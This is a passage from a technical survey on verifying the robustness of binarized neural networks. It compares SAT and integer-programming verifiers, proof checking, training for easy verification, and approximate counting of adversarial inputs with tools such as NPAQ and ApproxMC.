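| Images | Allowed change in grey levels | SAT | Integer program | Counterexample-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 130 | 171 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 165 | 188 |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 125 | 197 |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 170 | 198 |
| Photographic background | 1 | 191 | 143 | 191 |
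| Photographic background | 5 | 104 | 70 | 116 |

Integer programming solved the fewest cases in every row. On MNIST with a change of one grey level, it averaged less time than plain SAT (31.5 against 77.3 seconds), but the averages include only solved cases, and integer programming solved 50 fewer.

The number of solved cases is a poor measure of how well a method proves robustness unless we also know how many of the answers were "robust". On the 200 images with photographic backgrounds, plain SAT proved 138 robust to a change of one grey level. With a change of five grey levels, it proved only three robust, found adversarial inputs for 101 and left 96 undecided.

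These networks first turn each pixel into a bit by comparing it with a threshold. The L∞ bound lets any number of bits flip as long as their pixels are close to the threshold, so the allowed region is not a Hamming ball.

Jia and Rinard compared solvers on identical networks, which separates the solver's contribution from the network's. The small network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, and two ordinary layers. The large one has four convolutional and three ordinary layers. MiniSat received the constraints as clauses from sequential counters. Z3 is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines SAT with reasoning about other kinds of constraints, such as arithmetic. RoundingSat works with pseudo-Boolean inequalities. The table shows the mean solving time in seconds for 40 test images, with a limit of one hour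 per image:

| Network | MiniSatCS | MiniSat | Z3 | RoundingSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.002 | 2.249 | 0.089 | 0.048 |
| MNIST, large | 0.664 | 225.861 | 146.567 | 33.922 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.267 | 327.303 | 411.638 | 0.361 |

MiniSatCS had the lowest mean time in all the reported comparisons, by factors from 1.35 to about 5,100. The comparison with MiniSat is the most informative, because MiniSatCS is built on it. On the CIFAR-10 network, handling the constraints directly instead of encoding them as clauses made the solver more than a thousand times faster, but RoundingSat, which also avoids the encoding, was nearly as fast as MiniSatCS.

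Some networks remain hard to verify even with a better solver. The large MNIST network in the table was trained with a penalty on high thresholds. For a network of the same architecture trained without that penalty, MiniSatCS ran out of time on 70% of the images. Solving time also depends on how much the input is allowed to change. For a small MNIST network trained to resist changes of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the mean solving time was 0.0004 seconds at that bound and 0.0713 seconds at 0.3.

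For the most robust networks tested, building the formula took longer than solving it. With changes of up to 0.3, the large MNIST network needed 0.114 seconds per image to build the formula and 0.004 seconds to solve it. An exact verifier for an ordinary network of the same architecture needed about 204 seconds in total. That figure comes from another group's paper, so differences in hardware and training may account for part of the gap.

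Logical constraints also make it easy to verify several networks together. Jia and Rinard combined a small and a large MNIST network into a system that gives an answer only if both predict the same label. An attack succeeds if some allowed change makes both predict the same wrong label. Attacks succeeded on 17.2% of test images, compared with 33.6% for the small network alone and 22.4% for the large one, and the solver took 0.003 seconds per image on average. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from giving an answer may succeed more often.

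### Better integer programs

Integer programming did poorly in the 2018 comparison, but Kim and Luedtke improved it by analyzing the network one layer at a time. Some neurons have the same output for every allowed input, so the program can treat their outputs as constants. In a Hamming ball of radius k, for example, the number of true literals in a first-layer neuron can change by at most k. If a neuron with a threshold of 392 has 400 true literals, at least 397 remain true after three flips, so its output stays the same. Each constant reduces the possible inputs to the next layer, where more neurons may then be constant.

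A second step finds pairs of neurons that can each change but cannot take certain values together. If two neurons can never both output 1, the program adds the inequality xi + xj ≤ 1. Checking a pair requires solving a separate small integer program, but that program covers only one layer.

They tested nine networks with two to four hidden layers on ten MNIST digits each, with a limit of one hour per query. In 445 test cases that they ran with each version of the program, the results were as follows:

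| Version | Cases solved | Typical time in seconds | Typical number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic program | 376 | 212 | 9,228 |
| With tighter relaxations of single neurons | 370 | 259 | 9,501 |
| With constant neurons | 388 | 41 | 78 |
| With constant neurons and pairs | 431 | 26 | 7 |

The typical values are geometric means, which are less sensitive to extreme cases than ordinary averages. Tightening the relaxation of individual neurons did not help, even though weak relaxation is the main drawback of these programs. Information about how the neurons can behave jointly on the allowed inputs was more useful.

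Most of these tests bound the L1 distance on grey-scale images with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the largest network, which has 1,100 hidden neurons, the largest change the program could certify averaged 2.17 in the basic version and 3.88 in the best one. A certificate for 3.88 covers arbitrary changes to any three pixels. It also covers a change of one grey level in all 784 pixels (a total of 784/255, or about 3.07). The same program would also work for Hamming balls on black-and-white images.

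Kim and Luedtke compare integer programs only with each other, so their results do not show whether the best one can compete with MiniSatCS. Their networks are also dense, unlike the sparse ones on which MiniSatCS is fastest.

SMT extends exact methods to networks that mix binarized and ordinary neurons, which a purely Boolean formula cannot describe exactly. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 method of this kind by Amir and colleagues, and Kim and Luedtke list it among the methods that bound the L∞ distance. With ordinary neurons, however, floating-point rounding can again make the running program behave differently from the verified model.

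### Proofs that another program can check

When a solver reports that no adversarial input exists, we trust that it made no mistake in what may be millions of steps. But tools in the annual verification competition have repeatedly given wrong answers.

SAT solvers address this by writing a proof, a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause, which is a contradiction. A separate checker confirms that each clause follows from the constraints and the clauses before it. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it does not have to search. But MiniSatCS cannot produce such proofs because standard proof formats have no step for reified cardinality constraints, so Yang and colleagues added such a step.

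In their example, the constraint is x4 = [x1 + (not x2) + x3 ≥ 2], and the solver has already established that x4 is false. The new step derives the clause (not x1 or not x3). To check it, the checker assumes the opposite, that x1 and x3 are both true. Two of the three literals are then true, so x4 must also be true. This contradicts the fact that x4 is false, so the checker accepts the clause.

A second step of the same kind gives (x2 or not x3). The original formula also contains the clause (x1 or not x2). If x3 were true, the first derived clause would make x1 false and the second would make x2 true. That would violate the original clause, so the solver can add "not x3" to the proof as an ordinary step.

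The checker has been mathematically proved correct down to its machine code. The solver and the program that translates its output for the checker can both contain bugs, but at worst such a bug produces a proof that the checker rejects. To produce these proofs, the solver has to give up some shortcuts. For example, Yang and colleagues switched off the replacement of one variable by an equivalent one inside a neuron's constraint, because their proof format cannot express it.

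They tested the approach on a collection of 960 queries about Hamming balls. It comes from earlier work on counting adversarial inputs, which Shi and colleagues describe as reaching digit images of 10 by 10 pixels. In 835 queries an adversarial input exists, and the remaining 125 are robust. The table compares three ways of certifying those 125, with limits of 500 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory for each tool:

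| Representation and solver | Proved robust | Proof also checked |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses, CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| Pseudo-Boolean inequalities, RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| Native constraints, CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

The two older routes fail at different stages. On the clause route, the search is the bottleneck, and every proof CaDiCaL found passed the check. On the pseudo-Boolean route, RoundingSat solved nearly all the queries, but the checker could not finish 56 of its proofs in time. If anything, the comparison favors RoundingSat, because its proofs went through an ordinary checker rather than the formally verified one available for its format. Where both routes succeeded, CryptoMiniSat-BNN and its checker were on average 9 times faster than the clause route and 18 times faster than the pseudo-Boolean one.

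A solver that can produce proofs is not necessarily slower. With proof output turned off, CryptoMiniSat-BNN and MiniSatCS both solved all 960 queries. CryptoMiniSat-BNN took at most 75 seconds on any query, and MiniSatCS took at most 309 seconds.

While running test queries through the checker, Yang and colleagues also found and fixed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN that would have been hard to find by ordinary testing. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the constraint in terms of the opposite literals. For the majority neuron, "fewer than two inputs are true" becomes "at least two inputs are false". The solver changed the literals but not the records of which counter to update when a variable receives a value. As a result, it could fail to count x1 and x2 towards the required two when they became false, and report a conflict where there was none. A false conflict can eliminate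 real adversarial inputs, so the solver could wrongly declare a network robust.

According to Yang and colleagues, no fully verified proof checker existed in 2025 for the standard tools that verify ordinary neural networks.

A checked proof shows that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the right network. If the translation program used the wrong inequality sign when folding batch normalization for neurons with a negative scale, the solver could produce a valid proof about a different network from the one in use. One safeguard that takes little computation is to fix the formula's input bits to those of a few thousand test images, let the solver propagate, and compare the resulting labels with those from running the network. This can reveal a translation error, but ruling out errors for every input would require a proof about the translation program itself.

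## How does training change what can be verified, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Of two BNNs with the same layers and almost the same accuracy, one can take a solver milliseconds to verify and the other many minutes. Jia and Rinard trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with two different methods for setting weights to zero. The resulting networks had test accuracies of 97.59% and 97.35%, with 81% and 84% of their weights set to zero. When each pixel could change by up to ε = 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the solver needed an average of 756 seconds per image for the first network and 0.002 seconds for the second. Like nearly all results on training verifiable BNNs, these concern L∞ bounds, not bit flips.

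### Why some networks are hard for a solver

A SAT solver is fast when it can infer most values and has to guess only a few. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, explain why neurons often block inference. Suppose a neuron's output is h = [(not x1) + (not x2) + x3 ≥ 2] and x1 is true. If h is also true, the solver can infer that x2 is false and x3 is true. But the outputs of hidden neurons usually aren't known in advance, and without h the solver can't infer x2 or x3. It then has to guess another value, and a neuron with hundreds of binary inputs may require many guesses.

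A neuron's threshold also affects how easily the solver can infer its output. If a neuron has 100 literals and a threshold of 5, the solver can infer the output from any five true literals, but with a threshold of 50 it must know at least 50 literals. Jia and Rinard add that outputs are hardest to predict when the threshold is near half the number of literals. If the literals were fair coin flips, the neuron would output 1 about 54% of the time with a threshold of 50, and practically always with a threshold of 5. Very high thresholds are as easy for the solver as very low ones, because negating all the literals turns one into the other.

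### Learning which weights to drop

In a BNN without zero weights, every neuron reads every bit available to it. Ternary quantization adds zeros by comparing the real-valued copy W of each weight with a cutoff T. The network uses

sign(W) if |W| ≥ T, and 0 otherwise.

Narodytska and colleagues used cutoffs of 0.03 or 0.04 to reduce an MNIST network from 623,000 weights to 32,000 nonzero ones, and its accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4%. On two harder image datasets, accuracy rose by 2 and 4 points. Their program mostly ran out of memory on the dense networks, but on the sparse ones the solver decided at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting.

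In convolutional networks, ternary quantization leaves too many nonzero weights in some layers. The table compares the two small networks described at the start, the first trained with ternary quantization and the second with BinMask, which Jia and Rinard propose instead. The numbers of inputs are calculated from the network's architecture and the share of zeros in each layer.

| Layer | Neurons | Zeros, ternary | Zeros, BinMask | Inputs per neuron, ternary | Inputs per neuron, BinMask |
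|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3,136 | 16% | 91% | 13 of 16 | 1.4 of 16 |
| Second convolution | 1,568 | 40% | 90% | 154 of 256 | 26 of 256 |
| First ordinary layer | 100 | 84% | 83% | 251 of 1,568 | 267 of 1,568 |
| Last layer | 10 | 36% | 92% | 64 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

The first ordinary layer holds 94% of the weights, so it largely determines the total share of zeros. But a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of the image, and each position adds neurons to the formula. Across the whole network, the neurons have a total of about 309,000 inputs with ternary quantization and 71,000 with BinMask.

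BinMask gives each weight a second real number M, and the network uses

sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2.

If M is negative, the second factor is 0 and the weight disappears. Otherwise the factor is 1 and the weight is +1 or −1. Every M starts out positive, and training steadily shrinks the positive ones, so a small push from the gradient is enough to remove a weight that contributes little. Since W and M are separate, a weight can also switch from +1 to −1 without first becoming zero. Jia and Rinard (2023), in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, later applied the method to selecting input features and to sparsifying networks in general, and they suggest that this separation is the key to its success. (L0 in that title counts nonzero weights, not changed inputs.)

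The drop in mean time from 756 to 0.002 seconds is larger than the typical gain, because the solver reached its one-hour limit on 15% of the 40 test images for the ternary network, and those images account for most of the 756-second mean. The median fell from 4.3 to 0.002 seconds, a factor of about 2,000. On CIFAR-10, the mean fell from 0.267 to 0.003 seconds.

### Lowering the thresholds

On a larger MNIST network, BinMask alone did not help. The mean time was 2,595 seconds, against 2,522 with ternary quantization, and about 70% of the images timed out with either method. BinMask had again spread the zeros more evenly, but the thresholds averaged 119 and 115. Jia and Rinard therefore add a penalty to the training error, which they call cardinality bound decay. For a neuron written as "at most b of these literals are true", the penalty is

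η · max(b − 5, 0),

where η sets its strength. The table shows its effect on large BinMask networks trained to resist changes of ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| η | Mean b, MNIST | Mean time, MNIST | Test accuracy, MNIST | Mean b, CIFAR-10 | Mean time, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 s | 97.37% | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% |
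| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.75% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty gives almost all of the speed-up. Increasing the penalty to its strongest setting lowers test accuracy by another 5.6 points, while verified accuracy (the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust) rises only from 19.28% to 20.08%.

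A few neurons with high thresholds may be enough to keep a network hard to verify. Two large MNIST networks trained with the penalty but without attacks had similar mean thresholds, 4.3 with ternary quantization and 3.8 with BinMask. But the ternary network's highest threshold was 146, compared with 22 for the BinMask network, and its mean solving time was 886 seconds, compared with 0.66 seconds.

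Narodytska and colleagues instead train neurons not to switch when the input changes within the allowed range. Their program computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's value before the threshold step, and adds −tanh(1 + l·u) to the training error. This term is close to −1 if both bounds are well above zero or both are well below it, and close to +1 if l is well below zero and u is well above it. When the bounds have the same sign, the neuron cannot switch, and the verifier can replace its output with a constant. About 40% of the neurons became constant, and solving became three to six times faster.

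However, the neurons that can still switch may be enough to change the label. For one MNIST network, with changes of up to five grey levels, the solver found adversarial inputs for 13 of 100 images without the extra term and for 43 with it.

### Training with better attacks

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by attacking it during training and correcting its answers on the altered inputs. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the error, and returns it to the allowed range whenever it leaves. In a BNN this direction is unreliable, because it depends on the substitute slope of the straight-through estimator, which is 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. For a neuron whose value before the threshold step is r, Jia and Rinard use

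1 − tanh²(αr)

instead. At r = 2, the usual rule gives 0, so the attack gets no information through that neuron. The new rule gives 0.07 with α = 1 and 0.31 with α = 0.6. At the start of each pass through the training data, the program tries values of α between 0.6 and 3 and keeps the one that makes PGD succeed most often. This is adaptive gradient cancelling. For the large networks, the exact verifier also supplies adversarial inputs in the last ten passes for images on which PGD fails.

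The table compares these rules on the large CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255:

| Slope used in training and attack | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 between −1 and 1, else 0 | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| tanh rule, α = 1 | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Adaptive α | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adaptive α, plus verifier's inputs | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

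Fixing α = 1 gives slightly higher accuracy under attack than the adaptive rule, but its verified accuracy is more than five points lower.

### What attacks miss

The verifier is exact and decided every image, so the last two columns differ only because some images have an adversarial input that PGD did not find. With adaptive α, there are 461 such images among the 10,000 in the test set, almost a fifth of those that withstood the attack.

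The gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy can be far wider. Jia and Rinard trained a large MNIST network for ε = 0.1 and tested it at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 86.98% under attack but its verified accuracy was 40.14%, so more than half of the images that withstood the attack were not robust. Ranking networks by their accuracy under attack also gave the wrong order in one comparison at ε = 0.1. The network trained for that bound did better under PGD than one trained for 0.3 (95.47% against 94.82%), but its verified accuracy was lower (91.68% against 93.71%).

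An attack can overestimate robustness but never underestimate it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) expresses this as an inequality for the training error, in which the error on the attack's input is at most the true worst-case error, which is at most the error computed from sound bounds. The size of the overestimate depends on the attack's strength, and these figures all come from PGD with 100 steps. Kim and Luedtke describe an attack designed for BNNs that works backwards from the last layer, solving a small integer program for each layer. It might find some of the inputs that PGD missed.

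### The price compared with real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compare their BNNs with another group's real-valued networks of the same two architectures, which that group had trained to be robust and easy to verify. For each setting, the table gives the network with the higher verified accuracy:

| Data and ε | BNN, verified | BNN, test accuracy | Real-valued, verified | Real-valued, test accuracy |
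|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.68% | 97.46% | 95.6% | 98.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.59% | 96.36% | 80.68% | 97.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.49% | 47.35% | 45.93% | 61.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.55% | 35.00% | 20.27% | 40.45% |

The BNN's lead in the last row is uncertain because the verifier for the real-valued network ran out of time on 2.47% of the images. If all of these were robust, that network's verified accuracy would be 22.74%. Each BNN result also comes from a single training run. BNNs do better at small ε when trained for a larger ε, reaching 93.71% on MNIST at 0.1 and 32.18% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but on CIFAR-10 they still trail the real-valued network by nearly 14 points.

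Much of that gap probably comes from binarization itself. In *Truth-Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi (2022) trained a BNN and a real-valued network without attacks, using the same architecture and settings. The BNN reached 53.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.16% for the real-valued network. On MNIST the difference was only 1.5 points.

A peer reviewer of Jia and Rinard's paper asked whether larger BNNs could close the gap and still be faster to verify. The large BNN's verified accuracy was between 2 and 11 points higher than the small one's in all four settings, and verification took less than 0.2 seconds per image. That speed leaves plenty of room for bigger networks, although the threshold penalty might reduce their accuracy as well.

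### Progress since 2020

*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that keeps the exact logical form but gives up binary weights. Its networks are built from filters that take in a few bits and put out one bit, with real-valued weights in between. In the verification experiments, each filter reads nine bits. Nine bits have only 512 patterns, so a program can list the filter's output for each and translate the list into clauses for a general SAT solver. The paper reports verified accuracies of 95.12%, 66.24%, 32.32% and 21.08% for the four settings in the table above. These are better than the BNNs' for small changes and worse for large ones. However, the 2022 version lists the same test accuracies but verified accuracies that are higher by exactly 2, 20, 2 and 2 points. Retraining the networks would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the figures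 need an independent check.

Research on training real-valued networks for verification has continued too. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, takes the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Training on the resulting worst-case error makes networks easy to verify but less accurate, while adversarial training alone leaves them too hard to verify. As De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains, the best current methods combine the two. A simple version of the combined error is

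(1 − α) · (error on the attack's input) + α · (error computed from the bounds),

with α between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the slope rule.) According to De Palma, networks trained with such combined errors still pay for verifiability with a significant loss of ordinary accuracy. De Palma and Melis and colleagues both report better results when the network also learns to imitate an adversarially trained one.

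Reported gains in this field can also reflect weak baselines. *CTBENCH* (2024) retested many certified training methods under the same conditions and found that the advantage of recent methods shrank considerably once the older ones were properly tuned. Almost all methods also did better than their original papers had reported, so the figures for real-valued networks in the 2020 comparison are probably out of date.

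### Training against bit flips

None of the BNN training methods described here is designed for robustness in Hamming distance. The other methods that Kim and Luedtke list are designed to fit the data rather than to resist a given number of flips.

Some of the L∞ methods should carry over to Hamming distance. Sparse weights and low thresholds make each neuron easier for the solver to handle, whatever input changes are allowed. Sparsity in the first layer also limits how many neurons a flipped bit can directly affect. In the small MNIST network, each pixel feeds about 54 first-layer neurons with ternary quantization and about 6 with BinMask. PGD would need changes because it moves inputs in small steps, and a bit can only flip. Generating adversarial inputs with the verifier would not need changes, since the solver can treat a Hamming ball as another constraint.

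### Does easy verification favour simpler functions?

A network that gives every image the same label is trivial to verify and robust at any ε. Its verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%, because the test set has ten classes of equal size, so 22.55% is a modest result. Training for fast verification could push networks towards such constant functions, but the evidence for this is indirect because none of these works measures how complex the learned functions are.

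Low thresholds can make individual neurons nearly constant. Suppose a neuron reads 25 uniformly random bits. Flipping one particular bit changes the output in 16% of cases if the threshold is 13, but in only 0.0016% if it is 3. The second figure rises to 27% if each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time. A neuron with a low threshold can therefore still be informative if its literals are rarely true. *CTBENCH* reports that certified training gives real-valued networks sparser activations, meaning that fewer neurons are active at once, and the same may happen in BNNs.

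The effect on accuracy depends on the task. On MNIST, Narodytska and colleagues removed 95% of the weights with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the threshold penalty lowered the accuracy of Jia and Rinard's large network by about 4 points when it was trained without attacks and by 13 to 19 points when it was trained with them. The penalty seems to have removed capacity that the network was using.

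On CIFAR-10, this loss of accuracy came with a gain in robustness. In a sample of 40 images, the solver proved none robust for the network without the penalty and left 5% undecided, but it proved 20% robust for a network with the penalty. The same comparison on MNIST is inconclusive. Without the penalty, the solver proved 5% of the images robust and timed out on 65%, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 70%. With the penalty, the share was 52%, so the network without the penalty may have been more robust.

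## How can the inputs that break a network be counted?

A network gets the verdict "not robust" whether one input in the ball changes the label or half of them do. Of the 960 queries in the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, 835 get this verdict. The benchmark comes from Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*. They argue that some adversarial inputs are to be expected because training involves chance, and that knowing how many there are is more informative than knowing that some exist.

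The counting question is how many inputs within k flips of x receive a different label. It uses the same formula as the yes/no query, but the solver now has to count the solutions instead of finding one. The table gives the answers for the two small networks at 000:

| Flips allowed | Inputs in the ball | Adversarial, majority neuron | Adversarial, parity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
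| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

With two flips allowed, the ball around 000 contains every input except 111. The majority neuron changes its label on 011, 101 and 110, so 3 of the 7 inputs are adversarial. The parity network also has 3 adversarial inputs, but they are 001, 010 and 100, which are only one flip away.

### Why exact counting is hard

Counting the inputs that break a network is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because a count of zero means that the network is robust. It can also be much harder. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) points out that counting is intractable even for formulas without negations, although setting every variable to true satisfies any such formula.

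Baluta and colleagues prove that counting the inputs with a given property is #P-hard for BNNs. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, where each solution is quick to check. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would make all of them fast to solve. The proof turns each clause of a CNF formula into a neuron, as the earlier hardness proofs for yes/no questions do. The network should then output 1 on exactly as many inputs as the formula has solutions.

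As written, the proof needs two repairs. The constant in the clause neurons is one too large, so they output 1 even when every literal is false. Each occurrence of a variable also gets its own input, so the property must require copies of the same variable to agree. Otherwise the formula (x1) and (not x1), which has no solution, would become a network that accepts one input. The result carries over to Hamming balls if we start from an input that violates some clause and allow every bit to flip.

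An approximate count is hard to guarantee too. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no general polynomial-time randomized method can achieve a chosen relative error unless NP = RP. RP contains the yes/no problems for which a fast randomized program never wrongly answers "yes" and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are equal. A count guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the truth would also settle whether the formula has a solution, because it must be 0 when there are no solutions and positive when there is at least one.

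### When sampling is enough

A simpler approach is to draw random inputs from the ball, run the network on each and count how many change the label. By a standard bound, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate the share of adversarial inputs to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the ball is. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses sampling to decide whether a property holds for less than a chosen fraction of inputs. Its method needs only independent samples, so it does not depend on the network's internal structure.

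Sampling fails when adversarial inputs are rare. If none of the 18,400 samples is adversarial, the share of inputs that are adversarial is probably below 0.016%. But an image of 100 bits has about 79 million neighbours within five flips, so up to about 13,000 of them could still be adversarial. Estimating the count to within a factor of 1.8 requires roughly ten adversarial samples. Finding that many takes about 100 samples if 10% of inputs are adversarial, but 10 trillion if one in a trillion is.

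### Counting by halving

Hashing-based counters avoid this problem by using a SAT solver to find the rare solutions. The best known is ApproxMC, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, describe line by line. Its main tool is a random parity constraint, which requires the number of true bits in a randomly chosen set to be odd, or to be even. Each solution satisfies such a constraint with probability one half. With the settings used for BNNs, the method works as follows:

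1. Ask the solver for up to 72 solutions. If there are fewer, the solver has found them all and the count is exact.
2. Otherwise, add random parity constraints until fewer than 72 solutions remain.
3. List the remaining solutions, and multiply their number by 2 for each constraint added.
4. Repeat the procedure with new random constraints, and return the median of the results.

Suppose a formula has a million solutions. After 14 constraints, about 1,000,000/2^14, or 61, should remain. If the solver finds 58, the estimate is 58 × 16,384 = 950,272.

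The number of inputs left in the last step has to be fairly large. For example, the majority neuron has three adversarial inputs, 011, 101 and 110. Requiring an odd number of ones among x1 and x2 leaves two of them, which gives an estimate of 4, while requiring an even number leaves one, which gives an estimate of 2. These estimates average to the true count of 3. But a parity constraint on all three bits leaves either all three inputs or none, so the estimate is 6 or 0.

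With more solutions, such accidents largely cancel out. Any two solutions survive a random constraint independently, so the variance of the number remaining is at most its average. If the average is 61, the standard deviation is at most 7.8, or 13% of the average.

Parity constraints are awkward for an ordinary SAT solver. A random parity constraint on 100 input bits involves about 50 of those bits, and expressing a 50-bit constraint directly takes 2^49 clauses. ApproxMC therefore uses CryptoMiniSat, which handles parity constraints natively.

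### What the guarantee promises

For a tolerance ε and an allowed failure probability δ, the estimate c of a true count S satisfies

S/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)·S with probability at least 1 − δ.

Baluta et al. and Yang et al. both set ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If the true count is 1,000, the estimate lies between 556 and 1,800 with a probability of at least 0.8. This probability comes from the random constraints, so the guarantee holds for every formula, even one with very few solutions among a huge number of inputs.

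The tolerance determines how many solutions the solver has to list. Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, give the usual limit as

9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².

This is about 72 for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1. When Baluta and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.8 to 0.1 on three formulas, counting took about 16 times as long, but the counts changed by at most about 10%.

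Greater confidence requires more repetitions. With ε = 0.8, the older analysis required 21 runs to reach 90% confidence and 117 to reach 99.9%. Yang and Meel reduced these numbers to 5 and 19. They observed that the median can be too low only if at least half of the runs are too low, and that the same holds for estimates that are too high. They also rounded very small counts of remaining solutions up to a fixed minimum, which made low estimates rarer. In *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025), Lei, Takisaka and colleagues chose the algorithm's internal settings by solving an optimization problem, which made the algorithm 1.65 to 2.46 times faster.

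In practice the estimates are much more accurate than guaranteed. On formulas that an exact counter could also solve, Yang and Meel found an average error of 0.1, while the guarantee allows 0.8. Four estimates fell slightly outside the allowed range. Yang and Meel attribute this to a bug in a program that simplifies the formulas before counting.

### Keeping the encoding from changing the count

An encoding that gives correct yes/no answers can still give the wrong count. Baluta and colleagues write each neuron's constraint as a cardinality network, the sorting-based encoding mentioned earlier. Its smallest part compares two bits. For the condition x1 + x3 ≥ 2, this part has one output, y1, for "at least one is true" and another, y2, for "both are true", and the formula requires y2 to be true. The condition has only one solution, x1 = x3 = 1, but the clauses allow y1 to take either value,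 so the formula has two solutions. Twenty such free variables would multiply the count by about a million.

One way to prevent this is to let the inputs determine every helper variable, as the equivalences in a sequential counter do. Another is projected counting, which counts the different settings of the input bits and ignores all other variables. Baluta and colleagues call an encoding equi-witnessable if the projected count is correct because two conditions hold:

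- Every solution of the original problem extends to at least one solution of the encoding.
- Every solution of the encoding, restricted to the original variables, solves the original problem.

Projection removes duplicates, but it cannot fix violations of the second condition, such as encoding only one direction of a neuron's equivalence. In the encoding of Baluta and colleagues, the inputs determine the output of every neuron, and only the helper variables inside the cardinality networks can vary. They prove that equi-witnessable encodings can be combined if they share no helper variables, so a program can encode the neurons one at a time.

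### What NPAQ found

Baluta and colleagues built this method into a tool called NPAQ. They tested it on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters each. These tests produced 1,056 formulas, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of them within 24 hours each. Of the 31 formulas it did not solve, 27 came from the largest architecture.

The robustness experiments used 30 test images per network, all black-and-white digits of 10 by 10 pixels. The table gives the average share of adversarial inputs. For three or more flips, each percentage is a share of the inputs at exactly that distance.

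| Hidden neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

Baluta and colleagues note that the most accurate network also has the most adversarial inputs. This is true only at five flips, where NPAQ ran out of time on 17 of that network's 30 images. The average of 38.7% therefore seems to cover only the other 13 images, which may not be typical.

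They also tested two forms of adversarial training. One adds pre-generated adversarial inputs to the training data, and the other generates new ones during training. They applied both to all four architectures and examined each network after one and five passes through the data. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the adversarially trained network had more adversarial inputs within two flips than the normally trained one.

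This is weak evidence that the training did harm. The largest increase in the average number of adversarial inputs was from 518 to 961, a factor of 1.86. Two estimates that are each off by a factor of 1.8 in opposite directions could differ by a factor of 3.24 even if the true counts were equal. Typical errors are much smaller, and averaging over 30 images should reduce them further, so many of the differences are probably real. But each architecture had only one plain network, so those differences may be due to chance in training rather than the defences.

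Checking every input would have given an exact count and removed the doubt about estimation error. Of the 960 robustness queries, 600 use a ball of radius 2 around a 100-bit image, which contains only 5,051 inputs. A ball of radius 5 contains 79 million, but a processor that compares 64 bits at a time could run the largest network on all of them in about 6 × 10^10 steps, which takes minutes. The benchmark is useful for comparing counters, although every ball in it is small enough to check exhaustively. This becomes impractical for a 784-bit image, where a ball of radius 5 has about 30,000 times as many inputs.

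NPAQ's other two applications do involve spaces too large to list. In a trojan attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen label to any image that contains a certain pattern. One such network gave the chosen label to 77.7% of test images with the pattern, but to only 0.19% of the 2^96 possible images with it. Sampling about 5,000 images would still estimate the 0.19% share to within a factor of 1.8.

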